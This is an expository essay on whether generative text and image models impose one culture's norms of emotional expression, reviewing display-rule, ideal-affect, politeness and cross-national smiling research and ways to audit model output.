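# How generative models impose culturally specific norms of emotional expression

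## What a norm of emotional expression is, and how a model could impose one

Societies differ in which feelings they expect people to show, and how strongly. A broad smile in an identity photograph looks friendly in one country and odd in another. Someone who mentions passing a driving test may hear whoops from one group of friends and a quiet "good" from another, and neither group is being rude. Generative models, which produce text or pictures on request, now supply smiles and congratulations to people in all of these places, and researchers have begun to ask whether the output follows one culture's expectations everywhere. The answer matters for pluralistic alignment, the aim that a model serve people with differing values and norms, not just one group.

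A 2026 case illustrates the worry and how hard it is to confirm. Joe Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese* (2026) relays reporting by Wired that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, often answers questions in Chinese with an offer of emotional support that means "I will catch you steadily". The sentence irritates Chinese speakers enough that some have drawn the chatbot as a giant inflatable airbag. Index.vn's *ChatGPT's "I will catch you" line unsettles millions of Chinese users* gives one explanation from the same story, which is that "I've got you" sounds natural in English but long-winded when rendered in Chinese. On that reading, Chinese users are getting an English way of comforting people in Chinese words. But the phrase may grate simply because ChatGPT repeats it so often, and Wilkins notes that English speakers complain about the chatbot's verbal tics too. Users would make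 the same jokes whether the cause was a foreign norm, a clumsy translation or repetition.

### Display rules and ideal affect

A display rule is a learned social norm about which emotions to show, hide, soften or exaggerate, to whom and when. According to *Emotion Norms, Display Rules, and Regulation in the Akan Society of Ghana*, people following such a rule may dampen, intensify, neutralize, qualify or mask a feeling, or fabricate one they do not have. *Are you really smiling?* explains that the right response depends on who is showing the emotion, who is watching, where they are and what the emotion is. It applies these conditions to emojis as well as faces, which is relevant to chatbots because they have only words and symbols to work with.

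*The Expression Regulation Scale (ERS)* (Monaghan, Shou and colleagues, 2025) measures display rules numerically. In the study, 1,013 people in the United Kingdom rated how much they thought they should express each of 64 emotions, using a slider from −100 (hide it completely) through 0 (express it as felt) to 100 (express much more than felt). Smiling politely at someone one is indifferent to seeing would score above zero, and holding back tears at the office would score below it. Researchers cannot place a chatbot on this scale because the scale compares expression with feeling, and there is no agreed way to measure what a chatbot feels, if it feels anything. Audits of models therefore compare the emotion a model displays with what some group of people display, or think they should display.

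Ideal affect is the feelings that people in a culture would like to have, as distinct from those they do have. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai and her colleagues measure it with a questionnaire on which people rate, from 1 to 5, how much they actually feel excited, calm, sad and so on in a typical week, and then how much they would ideally like to. The states differ in valence, which is how pleasant a feeling is, and in arousal, which is how activated or calm it is. Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, calm is pleasant and low in arousal, fear is unpleasant and high in arousal, and dullness is unpleasant and low in arousal.

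Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, pooled 124 datasets with more than 31,000 participants and found that cultural groups differed more in the feelings they wanted than in the feelings they had. European Americans valued excitement and other pleasant, high-energy states more than East Asian Americans and East Asians did. According to Tsai, this is because American culture encourages people to change their surroundings to suit themselves, which excitement helps them do, while East Asian cultures encourage people to adjust to others, and calm helps them attend to what is around them.

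The two ideas identify different mistakes. A model breaks a display rule if it draws a grin on a mourner. If it draws a wide, open-mouthed grin where people prize a small, calm smile, it gets the valence right but the arousal wrong, and a researcher who only counts smiles will miss the error. Such details can have consequences. *Self- and Other-Orientation in High Rank* describes a hypothetical hiring task in which applicants who expressed excitement were more likely to get the job in the United States than in China. If that carries over to real hiring, a chatbot that writes every cover letter enthusiastically helps some applicants more than others.

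### Politeness and face

Much of the emotional tone of a chatbot's reply lies in how it greets, praises, hedges or refuses, which linguists study as politeness. *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987), the account that has dominated the field, is based on face, the public self-image that each person wants to claim. Positive face is the wish that others approve of what one wants, and negative face is the wish that others not get in one's way. A refusal threatens the hearer's positive face and a request threatens their negative face, so speakers soften both.

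Speakers can soften a request or criticism by claiming closeness, with compliments, jokes and signs of shared interest (positive politeness), or by respecting distance, with apologies, hedges and formality (negative politeness). How much softening an act needs depends on its weight, which Brown and Levinson write as W = D + P + R. D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition the culture considers the act to be. The scheme is universal but allows for local manners, because societies assign different values to the three terms. In a chatbot, "Great question, I'd love to help!" claims closeness and "You may wish to consider" keeps a distance. Any fixed mixture of the two will seem pushy to some users or cold to others.

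Brown and Levinson based the scheme on close study of Tamil, the Mayan language Tzeltal, and English. Critics, many of them specialists in other languages, object that the wish to act unimpeded is an Anglo-American preoccupation. Haugh (2006), in *Emic Perspectives on the Positive-Negative Politeness Distinction*, cites the linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto's argument that Japanese speakers care most about their position in the group and the group's acceptance, not personal territory. He also describes a host who, speaking Chinese, offered an Australian guest tea and biscuits. The guest was not hungry and, out of consideration, declined with thanks, but the host put biscuits on his plate anyway. On Haugh's account, Chinese politeness combines restraint with sincerity, so the host took the refusal as restraint and insisted in order to show that her offer was sincere.

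Defenders reply that the formula already covers the Japanese case, because W is large whenever distance or power is large, even if nobody is imposing on anybody, so honorifics are to be expected. Haugh thinks this reply abandons the distinction it is meant to save. Telling a superior that today is Saturday calls for careful language in Japanese, yet it threatens neither kind of face. He prefers a more abstract pair, connectedness and separateness, which each culture interprets in its own way. Others would keep more of the original theory. Pizziconi (2003), in *Re-examining politeness, face and the Japanese language*, argues that speakers use Japanese honorifics strategically, much as English speakers use their own polite forms. O'Driscoll, in *Brown & Levinson's face* (2007), finds positive and negative face particularly useful for comparing interaction across cultures.

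This dispute matters for testing chatbots. Warmth and distance seem safe enough for describing what a reply contains, but using them to score how polite it is is riskier. If the scale was fitted to English, a model that follows English norms of politeness could score highly for every culture. The obvious check is to have people from the culture in question judge the replies.

### How developers train the models

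A chatbot starts as a language model. Developers train it on a vast quantity of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next, and in the process it picks up patterns of language, expression and opinion (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In post-training, developers give it examples of good answers and reward the kinds of answer that human raters or other AI systems prefer. Text-to-image models learn from pictures with captions. In the common method, developers add random noise to each picture and train the model to remove it, using the caption as a guide. The finished model can then turn pure noise into a new picture, guided by a prompt such as "a teacher in Lagos". The prompt does not mention the teacher's expression, so training determines which expressions are likely. Because each picture starts from different noise, one smiling teacher reveals little about how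 often the model produces smiles. Auditors therefore request many pictures and report the smile rate, the share of faces that they code as smiling.

### Four claims

The complaint that AI spreads American cheerfulness around the world contains at least four claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that a model has a default, meaning what it produces when the prompt specifies neither an emotion nor a culture. To show this, a researcher needs only many such prompts and a consistent tendency in the results. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) gave language models statements of intention, such as a plan to campaign for a candidate, and found that replies often opened with praise like "That's great to hear!" The paper notes that such praise is not universal and treats it as a normative stance. TechRadar's *ChatGPT isn't just hyping you up* quotes a similar complaint about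 ChatGPT's "one-size-fits-all enthusiasm".

Claiming that the default belongs to a particular culture requires further evidence. Researchers need human baselines, meaning measured behaviour or judgments from several named populations, and the model must match one population more closely than the rest. The labels "Western" and "American" are often too coarse. Haugh contrasts American talk shows, with their elaborate compliments, with an Australian one where the host may tease a guest as long as the teasing is friendly. Valuing excitement is also not unique to the West, as the term is usually understood. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, which compares Japan and Brazil, describes Latin American cultures as valuing excited states over calm ones. A gushing chatbot might be as close to Brazilian ideals as to American ones, or it might sound like a customer-service script and match no population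 at all.

Persistence means that the default survives when the prompt names another culture. Testing for it requires comparing answers to the same prompt with and without the culture named. The University of Copenhagen's *ChatGPT promotes American norms and values* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's answers reflected American values even when the questions concerned other countries. This is suggestive, but the finding is about values rather than emotion and comes from a 2023 chatbot. Writing to a model in another language is a separate test from naming a country, since a Japanese prompt need not mention Japan. Nikolova Stoupak, Lejeune and Schaeffer-Lacroix designed a language test in *Does ChatGPT Adapt Itself to the Language Used and the Audience It Implies?*, scoring answers in seven languages, including English, for their independence from an English baseline.

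The most consequential claim is that generative models change how people express themselves. Testing it requires studying people as well as model output, preferably by assigning some of them to use a model and others not. Such an effect is at least plausible. *Emotion perception across cultures* argues that long exposure to the intensity of expression usual in one's culture shapes the mental prototypes with which one reads faces. If generated faces became a large part of what people see, those prototypes might shift. But the argument concerns lifelong exposure, so it doesn't establish that a few years of synthetic pictures would do the same. People can also notice a model's manner and laugh at it, as the airbag cartoons show.

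These claims are independent. A model's default could change how people write even if it matches no culture, and it could match American norms without changing its users.

### Level errors and flattening

Suppose that people smile in 40% of portraits in country A and 70% of portraits in country B. To audit an image model, a researcher asks it for portraits of people from each country and counts the smiles.

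| | Country A | Country B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Model | 85% | 88% | 3 points |
| Level error | 45 points | 18 points | |

A level error means that a model shows more or less of an expression than the population it depicts or addresses. The model here draws too many smiles for both countries, by 45 points for A and 18 for B. Flattening means that a model shows smaller differences between cultures than actually exist, and here a gap of 30 points has shrunk to 3. That 27-point reduction equals the difference between the two level errors. A model that drew smiles at rates of 60% for A and 90% for B would be 20 points too high for both countries but would preserve the gap. One that drew them at 55% for both would match the average across the two countries but erase the gap, so an audit that reported only the average would find no error.

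Percentages also cannot exceed 100. If 85% of the model's faces from A smile, 115% of its faces from B would have to smile to preserve the gap. A large enough level error therefore forces some flattening, so an audit that reports both may not have found two separate faults. A finer measure, such as the width of the smile, might show a difference that the smile rate does not capture.

A sample of 100 pictures per country is enough to tell a small gap from a large one. The standard error on the model's 3-point gap is about 5 points, so the true gap could be 0 or 10 points, but it is very unlikely to be 30.

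These figures are not enough to conclude that the model has imposed B's norm on A. The model's rate of smiling is also higher than B's, and a third country might lie closer to 85% than B does. The researcher would also want to know how often the model draws smiles when the prompt mentions no country, and whether the human portraits are the same kind of picture as the generated ones. Wedding and passport photographs from the same town would give very different baselines.

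### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

A and B are countries because a prompt can name a country and a survey can sample one, but countries are rough units of culture. The Akan, whose emotion norms researchers have studied through proverbs, are only part of Ghana's population. Haugh warns that his sketches of Chinese, Japanese, American and Australian politeness describe only mainstream speakers. Earlier research had also found that setting and relationship both affect what people think they should show, so Monaghan and colleagues asked each British respondent about four situations, covering close and distant others in public and in private.

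Even the label "American" is too broad to describe a single norm. In a 2006 study that Tsai and colleagues revisit, Chinese Americans valued excitement as much as European Americans did, and valued calm more than either European Americans or Chinese people in Hong Kong. The pooled data also show differences among East Asian groups and by age, gender and social class. European Americans came to value calm states more over the two decades of data, so a baseline from 2002 may no longer describe them accurately.

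National averages can still reveal an error of 45 points, but they are much less useful for deciding what any one picture or reply should look like. A model that put smiles on 40% of faces from country A would match the human baseline, but it could show people smiling at funerals and looking solemn at weddings.

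## Laboratory and questionnaire studies of display rules

Anyone who claims that a model produces too many smiles needs to know how much people smile and how much they think they should. Psychologists began gathering that evidence in the 1960s, during a debate over whether facial expressions are the same everywhere. The American psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed the concept of display rules in 1969 to reconcile the two sides. They held that all humans share a set of expressions. Ekman (1993) explains that differing display rules can conceal these shared expressions. Mourners in two countries might feel the same urge to cry but look quite different, because only one country accepts crying in public.

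### The universality dispute

Most of the early evidence for shared expressions came from photographs. Researchers in 21 countries showed people posed faces and asked them to choose an emotion word for each from a short list. Ekman (1999), in *Facial Expressions*, reports that majorities chose the expected word for happiness, sadness and disgust in all 21 countries, for surprise in 20, for fear in 19 and for anger in 18. People might have learned these faces from films and magazines, so Ekman visited the South Fore of Papua New Guinea, who had seen neither. They heard a short story and pointed to the face that fitted it. Their choices matched those of people in the other countries, except that they did not distinguish fear from surprise.

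The psychologist James Russell objected that giving people a list of words steers their answers. Ekman replied that people give much the same answers in their own words, citing one of Russell's studies. Canadians, Greeks and Japanese had labeled six faces in their own words, and the most common answer was the expected one in 17 of 18 cases. Evidence from blind athletes is harder to explain by learning. In *Culture and Emotional Expression*, Matsumoto compared sighted judo competitors at the 2004 Olympics with blind ones at the Paralympics, some of them blind from birth. The two groups used almost the same facial muscles after a match (a correlation of 0.94).

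In *Inside-Out*, Crivelli and Fridlund argue that the logic behind basic emotions is circular. An emotion counts as basic if it has a universal expression, and the expression then counts as proof that the person has the emotion. They call display rules an "escape clause". If people in different cultures agree about a face, their agreement is taken to confirm that the expression is universal, but if they disagree, a display rule is assumed to have interfered. They point out that nobody considered that display rules might have produced the agreement.

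Alan Fridlund's own theory, in *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later* (2015), treats facial expressions as tools for influencing other people, with no true expression underneath. In this view, a smile invites friendship or play whether or not the smiler is happy, and a sad face serves as a request for help. The two sides have moved closer on some points. Russell accepts some universality, and Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, who defend universal expressions, accept in *Debate* that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. Neither theory predicts that people everywhere will show the same expressions in company, so an audit of a model need not choose between them.

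### The stressful-film experiment

To demonstrate a display rule, Ekman and Friesen compared Japan with the United States, choosing Japan because of the popular notion that the Japanese are inscrutable. Male students in Tokyo and California watched a dull travelogue and then unpleasant films of surgery and accidents, while a hidden camera recorded their faces. People who did not know which film was playing coded the recordings. The two groups reacted very similarly when alone, and Matsumoto gives a correlation of 0.88 between them in how often each whole-face emotion appeared. When a scientist in a white coat later sat with the student during a stressful film, the Japanese students showed more positive expressions and fewer negative ones than the Americans. Ekman concluded that they were following a rule against showing distress to an authority, and were smiling to cover it.

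Fridlund has disputed this result since the 1990s. One of his minor objections is that a fifth of the students showed no facial activity at all, to which Ekman answered that the proportion was the same in both countries. A more serious problem is that only one of the experiment's two social conditions produced the difference, and the two sides disagree about which. According to Ekman, the groups looked alike when a graduate student interviewed them after they had watched alone, because the interview had not upset them enough to give them anything to hide. They differed only when they watched again with him in the room. According to Crivelli and Fridlund, the groups looked alike when they watched with the experimenter, and differed only when he interviewed them during a repeat viewing. If that is right, the Japanese students may have been smiling at the man questioning them, and their smiles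 need not have hidden any other emotion.

Fridlund also questioned the evidence that the two groups felt the same. The students had filled in questionnaires about their feelings, but Ekman never analysed them. He argued that students who hid their distress from an authority figure would also hide it on a form from the same person. He relied instead on earlier research showing that the films produced the same physiological response in Japanese and American viewers. His defence is fair, but it implies that display rules may also distort people's answers to questionnaires about display rules.

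The most damaging objection is that the students who watched alone may still have been following display rules. Fridlund and his colleagues had found that people sitting by themselves smile more if they believe a friend is taking part in the same study elsewhere. Ekman conceded in 1997 that some people may follow display rules even in private. As Fridlund says, this means the faces of the students who watched alone in Tokyo and California no longer show what expressions look like without rules.

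The experiment still found that two groups of students behaved differently in the same social situation, and a later study found something similar. Matsumoto reports that in 2001 he and a colleague compared individualists, who put personal goals first, with collectivists, who put the group first. In front of a higher-status experimenter, only the collectivists masked their negative feelings. They masked their positive feelings too, which looks more like general restraint than a habit of smiling through discomfort.

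### A survey of 32 countries

Filming people in dozens of countries is expensive, so researchers began asking them about their norms instead. In *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Display Rules* (1990), Matsumoto had Americans and Japanese rate how appropriate it is to show various emotions. He and his colleagues later ran the largest survey of this kind, questioning more than 5,000 people in 32 countries for *Mapping expressive differences around the world* (2008).

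Rychlowska, Miyamoto and colleagues later reanalysed the data and described the questionnaire in *Heterogeneity of long-history migration explains cultural differences in reports of emotional expressivity* (2015). The questionnaire covers 294 situations, which combine seven emotions, 21 kinds of people toward whom one might feel them, and two settings, public and private. One situation might involve anger at a female acquaintance in a restaurant. Respondents chose what they should do: show more than they feel, show exactly what they feel, show less, show it with a smile, hide it behind a smile, or show nothing. The researchers combined the answers into one expressivity score from 0 to 1.10, with higher values meaning more open expression. The respondents' average age was under 23, and 61% were women.

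| Country | Expressivity | Individualism (0–100) | Source countries since 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 0.523 | n/a | 3 |
| Canada | 0.520 | 80 | 63 |
| United States | 0.519 | 91 | 83 |
| Nigeria | 0.506 | 30 | 3 |
| India | 0.495 | 48 | 3 |
| China | 0.471 | 20 | 1 |
| Japan | 0.464 | 46 | 1 |
| Germany | 0.455 | 67 | 7 |
| Switzerland | 0.446 | 68 | 12 |
| Indonesia | 0.420 | 14 | 2 |
| Hong Kong | 0.399 | 25 | 3 |

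The differences are small. Hong Kong and Zimbabwe, at the two extremes, are 0.124 apart, or about 11% of the scale, and the well-known gap between the United States and Japan is less than half that. Some norms appeared everywhere, such as showing more emotion to members of one's own group than to outsiders.

People in more individualist countries tend to favour more emotional expression. The scores published by Rychlowska and colleagues have a substantial correlation, about 0.6, with Geert Hofstede's individualism ratings. *Emotion Norms, Display Rules, and Regulation in the Akan Society of Ghana* reports that the link held particularly for happiness and surprise, the emotions that an enthusiastic chatbot displays most. But there are many exceptions. Germans and Swiss favour less expression than Japanese and Chinese respondents do, and Canada is further from Switzerland than the United States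 is from Japan. There is therefore no single "Western" level of expression for a model to match.

Because the overall score averages over 294 situations, people who are open with their families and guarded with strangers can also get the same score as people who are moderately open with everyone. *Emotion Norms* describes a comparison of Japan, Canada and the United States in which Japanese respondents' rules for powerful emotions such as anger depended on whom they were with, while the North Americans' rules did not. A chatbot would need information about whether its user regards it as a friend, a clerk or a stranger, which the overall score does not provide.

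### Migration and the meaning of a smile

Rychlowska and colleagues looked to migration history to explain these differences. They used a table, built from genetic and historical records, that lists where the ancestors of each country's present population lived in the year 1500. A country's historical heterogeneity is the number of source countries listed for it, which is 1 for Japan and 83 for the United States. They reasoned that people who had grown up with the same customs could guess one another's feelings from the situation, while settlers who shared neither language nor customs had to make their feelings plain, and their descendants kept the habit.

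Heterogeneity alone accounts for 25% of the variation among the 32 country averages. In a regression that also included individualism, present-day diversity and how many people expect to move house, it accounted for 18%, and the whole model accounted for 70%. The 70% is less impressive than it sounds, because the model had seven predictors and only 22 countries with complete data. When the researchers controlled for Hofstede's individualism score alone, the correlation with heterogeneity fell from 0.50 to 0.34 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Migration history may well explain some variation that individualism does not, but 32 countries are too few to separate the two cleanly.

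The measure is also crude, because each source country counts once whether it supplied all of a population's ancestors or 0.002% of them, the smallest share that Niedenthal (2019) mentions. Zimbabwe, the most expressive country in the survey, has three source countries. Even specialists can describe the data as fitting the theory better than they do. Niedenthal names Israel as a country that favours expression and India as one that favours hiding it, but India's published score is higher (0.495 against 0.442).

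Rychlowska and colleagues asked 726 people in nine countries why people in their culture smile. Respondents rated 15 possible reasons, which fell into three groups. Some smiles express pleasure, such as being in a good mood. Affiliative smiles help build a bond, for example with someone the smiler would like to befriend. Dominance smiles negotiate rank, as when the smiler feels superior. A cluster analysis then divided the respondents into two groups, one giving more weight to affiliation and the other to dominance.

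Most Americans, Canadians and New Zealanders fell into the affiliation cluster. Most Japanese, Indonesian, Indian, French and German respondents fell into the dominance cluster, and Israelis divided about equally. On this evidence, people in Berlin or Paris are less likely than people in Toronto to take a stranger's smile as simple friendliness. Since Western countries fall into both clusters, an image model that gives every stranger a friendly grin may be better described as "North American" than "Western".

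The split correlates with historical heterogeneity at 0.82, but with nine countries, a few cases can produce a correlation that high. New Zealand has 12 source countries and France has 11, yet they are on opposite sides of the split. The three countries in the affiliation cluster are also English-speaking former colonies, so something else in their shared history could explain the result.

### Evidence from Africa

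Nigeria and Zimbabwe both rank low on individualism in the surveys that cover them, yet they favour open expression more than most of Europe does. Their samples were small, at 78 and 82 people, but they are evidence against equating collectivism with restraint, which is easy to do because research on display rules has so often compared Americans with East Asians.

*Emotion Norms* uses proverbs to study display rules among the Akan of Ghana, because people there rarely state such rules outright. The researchers read a collection of 7,015 proverbs and found 285 that concern emotion. About 21% of those advise showing or feeling less emotion, and 7% advise more. According to the proverbs, shame should be concealed, and an elder who needs to cry "cries in his head". They treat pride as arrogance and the start of trouble, but approve of congratulating others on a success. They don't always recommend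 restraint, and one warns that other people will exploit a person who is afraid to show displeasure.

This is good evidence that the rules depend on the emotion and on the person's rank, but poor evidence that the Akan are more restrained than anyone else. The researchers analysed no other culture's proverbs, and English speakers also say that pride comes before a fall. The same paper mentions a more direct comparison, which found that Quebecers take wrinkles around the eyes as a sign that a smile is sincere and Gabonese people do not. An image model that adds the wrinkles to make a smile look warm is using a cue that doesn't work everywhere.

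### Wanting to feel excited or calm

Display rules concern the emotions people show, while Jeanne Tsai's affect valuation theory starts with ideal affect, the emotional states people value. Tsai proposes that culture shapes these ideals more than it shapes people's actual feelings, which depend more on temperament. She also proposes that people seek out the states they value and respond well to others who display them. Her team has, for instance, linked ideal affect to the smiles in leaders' official photographs.

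The questionnaire findings described earlier fit a simple West-to-East scale better for excitement than for calm. Chinese Americans value calm more than Chinese people in Hong Kong do, which such a scale would not predict.

Suppose that a student in Beijing gets an excellent mark and gives a small smile. She may be thrilled but hiding it because of a display rule, or she may hold calm as an ideal and feel quietly pleased. A photograph cannot distinguish the two, but her reaction to a chatbot's reply might. In a private chat, a student who had been hiding her excitement could enjoy loud congratulations, while one who prefers calm would find them tiresome even there. The second explanation fits research cited in *Emotion Norms*, in which Asian participants savoured positive emotions less than European Americans, who preferred not to dampen theirs.

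### What people's faces do

In *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies of the facial expressions people make. In 14, researchers provoked spontaneous expressions or observed them in real life. In four, people posed, one used both methods, and two used pictures from the internet. The reviewers conclude that spontaneous expressions are largely alike across cultures, varying somewhat in strength and frequency, and that posed expressions vary more.

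The contrast is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In the review's table, 8 of the 14 studies of spontaneous expressions and all four studies of posed expressions found cultural differences. But only two of the posed studies compared countries. Of the other two, one tested only Japanese adults and one compared children in Paris with children on the French Riviera. Among the spontaneous studies, there are three pairs of papers in which both papers appear to describe the same participants. The review also counts findings without pooling effect sizes, so it gives the film experiment, with 50 students, the same weight as a study with 740,984 participants.

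The most common finding is that East Asian participants show less emotion or mask it more. European American three-year-old girls smiled more than Chinese and Chinese American girls of the same age. Japanese children showed less pride, shame and sadness during games than European American or African American children. But among Olympic athletes, those from collectivist countries displayed shame more strongly than those from individualist ones. Company also matters. Chinese boys smiled more intensely when they played a computer game in a team than when they played alone, but Dutch boys did not.

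Timing and occasion can outweigh nationality. Matsumoto photographed 84 judo medallists and fifth-place finishers from 35 countries at the Athens Olympics and found no cultural difference in their expressions at the end of a match. Because he had so few athletes and had to group them into three broad regions, he could easily have missed a moderate difference. A later analysis of the same athletes, which Gallant and colleagues include, found that athletes from collectivist countries began to mask their feelings within seconds. None of the silver medallists smiled when they lost the final. At the medal ceremonies, 54 of 56 athletes smiled, and Matsumoto again found no difference between regions.

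A portrait is a posed expression, so studies of posing are probably the better guide to what an image model should draw. The broadest of the four posed studies covered 22 emotions in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. It found a core expression for each emotion that the five countries shared, along with 104 local variations, or "accents", such as an open-mouthed pucker for positive emotions in India and a lowered head for negative emotions in China. A model could produce smiles at the right rate in all five countries and still reproduce none of these accents.

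### From stated norms to behaviour

Differences between countries in norms may not match their differences in behaviour, either in kind or in size. Niedenthal describes a study in which researchers filmed 866,726 people in 31 countries while they watched advertisements. With other national characteristics held constant, people in the most heterogeneous countries, such as the United States, smiled for about twice as long as people in the least heterogeneous, such as China. In the 32-country survey, the American and Chinese scores differ by only 0.048. The two measures have different scales, and the advertisements may have been funnier to some audiences than to others. Still, Americans and Chinese people probably differ in how much they smile, despite their similar survey scores.

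Self-reports can also exaggerate a difference. *Emotion Norms* cites a study in which Americans approved of expressing most emotions more than Japanese respondents did. Part of the gap was associated with a difference in self-deceptive enhancement, the tendency to hold an overly favourable view of oneself. Some of the Americans may therefore have described themselves as more open and genuine than they are. A language model that learned American norms from what Americans write about themselves could pick up the same flattering picture.

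The survey's country averages are an even weaker guide to individuals. In *The contribution of individualism vs. collectivism to cross-national differences in display rules*, Matsumoto, Takeuchi and colleagues measured each participant's own values in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Russia, because people in the same country do not all share its supposed outlook. Niedenthal also reports regional differences within the United States, with people smiling and laughing more in states that have had a larger share of immigrants since 1850.

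When two countries' averages differ only slightly, their individual scores overlap heavily. If individual expressivity scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 in both the United States and Japan, a randomly chosen American would favour more expression than a randomly chosen Japanese person about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. A chatbot that toned down its replies for everyone in Japan would suit the average user there slightly better but would still misjudge many people.

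## Cross-national studies of who smiles and how smiles are judged

A smile in a generated portrait can be out of place because people in the country depicted don't smile in pictures of that kind, or because viewers there think less of someone who does. Researchers have usually measured the two separately, and for some countries the findings conflict.

### How viewers judge a smiling stranger

For *Be Careful Where You Smile* (2015), Krys, Vauclair and colleagues analysed answers from 4,519 university students in 44 cultures. Most of these are countries, but India and South Africa supplied two samples each. Each student saw photographs of eight people, four smiling and four with neutral faces, and rated from 1 to 7 how well words such as "smart", "stupid", "honest" and "false" described them. Half of the students saw the same eight people with the expressions swapped, so differences in how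 clever the individuals looked cannot explain the results.

The researchers report the effect of a smile as Cohen's d, the average rating of smiling faces minus the average rating of neutral faces, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread). The division puts results from different places on one scale. Across the whole sample, the standard deviation of intelligence ratings was about 0.77 points. If it was similar everywhere, smiling raised a person's intelligence rating by about three-quarters of a point in Germany (d = 1.01) and lowered it by about 0.3 points in Japan (d = −0.41).

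| Sample | Effect on judged intelligence (d) | Effect on judged honesty (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.01 | 0.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| China | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| United Kingdom | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| United States | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Norway | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Poland | −0.02 | 0.43 |
| India (Karnataka) | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| France | −0.16 | 0.23 |
| Russia | −0.28 | 0.21 |
| South Korea | −0.36 | 0.52 |
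| Iran | −0.40 | 0.09 |
| Japan | −0.41 | 0.47 |
| India (Kerala) | −0.41 | 0.03 |

Smiling significantly raised judged intelligence in 18 cultures, lowered it in 6, and made no significant difference in the other 20. Geography predicts the results poorly, since Germany and France are far apart in the table, as are China and Japan. Folklore predicts them only slightly better. Krys and colleagues quote a Russian proverb that people who smile for no reason are stupid, and Russian students did rate smiling faces as less intelligent. But they also cite a guidebook's warning that Poles think smiling at strangers is stupid, and a Norwegian government joke that Norwegians may think a smiling stranger insane. Smiling made almost no difference to the intelligence ratings given by Polish and Norwegian students.

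The American score of 0.15 is close to the average for the 44 cultures, which is 0.13 (or 0.12 if all the students are pooled). Only 79 American students took part, so the margin of error is roughly ±0.2, and American students may not see smiling people as any cleverer. The belief that a smile makes someone look clever is much stronger in Germany and Switzerland, though a model that puts smiles on lawyers and doctors may reflect American norms in other ways.

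National averages can hide regional differences. In India, students in Kerala rated smiling faces lower than neutral ones by as much as Japanese students did, while students in neighbouring Karnataka rated the two almost the same. With about 100 students in each state, chance would not usually produce a gap this large. An average of the two states, about −0.2, would describe neither, yet a user who prompts a model for "a teacher in India" is asking for such an average.

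Smiling had a larger effect on ratings of honesty. Students in 37 of the 44 cultures rated smiling faces as more honest, and the average effect was 0.40. The effect was smaller in more corrupt countries, as the researchers had predicted. They reasoned that smiles are easy to fake, so people who meet a lot of dishonesty learn to discount them. The effect's correlations with several corruption indices were between 0.5 and 0.6 in absolute value, and the link remained after controls for national income, life expectancy and the rural share of the population.

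Part of that link may come from the questionnaire. In Karnataka, Kerala, Zimbabwe and the Maldives, where smiling barely affected judged honesty, ratings on the four words meant to measure honesty were also less consistent with one another. Their reliability was between 0.50 and 0.62, compared with an average of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Inconsistent answers widen the spread of ratings, which shrinks the effect size d even if people do trust a smile.

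The explanation for the intelligence results is less well supported. The researchers expected smiling to look foolish in societies low in uncertainty avoidance, which do less to make the future predictable, because a smile there expresses unjustified confidence. The correlation was strong (0.63) when they used society ratings from GLOBE, a large international research project, but it was −0.30 with Hofstede's index of the same name. The theory may be right about what GLOBE measured, but we cannot tell from the name alone what that was.

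Four of the eight faces were European American, two were African American and two were Indian, so the Japanese and South Korean students judged only people who looked foreign to them. They might react differently to a smiling compatriot, and the researchers call for studies of this. The faces also came without context, whereas a real portrait may appear on a CV or a wedding invitation.

### Asking people how much they smile, and filming them

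The number of countries that a population's ancestors came from is associated with more open expression in the display-rule survey, but has almost no correlation (0.09) with how clever a smile makes someone look. It is more strongly correlated with how much people smile. *Heterogeneity of long-history migration predicts smiling, laughter and positive emotion* (2018), by Niedenthal, Rychlowska and colleagues, used a Gallup poll in which nearly 149,000 adults in 142 countries answered the question "Did you smile or laugh a lot yesterday?" The share who said yes ranged from 42% to 89% across countries, with an average of 72%. Its correlation with the number of ancestral countries was 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between countries.

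Gallup asked the same question in a separate American poll. The states averaged 81%, which would put the United States above the international average but not at the top. The correlation between smiling and a state's immigration history was 0.46 in this poll. But the states ranged only from 76% to 86%, so this history matters little to how much any particular American smiles.

Self-reports depend on memory and on what people consider "a lot". They also reflect both how people feel and how readily they show it. In countries where more people reported smiling or laughing, more people also tended to report enjoying themselves (a correlation of 0.68). People in these countries may follow freer display rules, or they may have had a better day. Niedenthal and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate these explanations.

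Filming people avoids relying on their memory. In the 31-country study mentioned earlier, *Historical heterogeneity predicts smiling*, Girard and McDuff used webcams at market research facilities to record people watching advertisements. Software trained on frames labelled by human coders then checked each video frame for raised lip corners. Its measurements of how long people smiled agreed well with the coders' own.

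The average American smiled 12.5% of the time, the most of any country, and the average Indonesian 1.7%. Egyptians came second at 10.9%, ahead of the British at 9.3%. China (3.4%), Japan (2.8%) and India (2.4%) were near the bottom. Six national characteristics together accounted for 48% of the variation, but only migration history contributed significantly independently of the others. The sample included almost no European countries, so it can't show whether Americans smile more than Germans or Swedes.

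The American figure comes from 897 people, compared with 332,673 in India, but that is still enough for a reasonable average. The choice of advertisements is a bigger worry, because each country's participants watched commercials typical of their own television. The scoring could also have distorted the comparison, because people watched between one and ten advertisements and the researchers kept only the one at which each person smiled longest. Someone who watched ten had more chances to find one amusing, so a country could score higher merely because its participants watched more advertisements.

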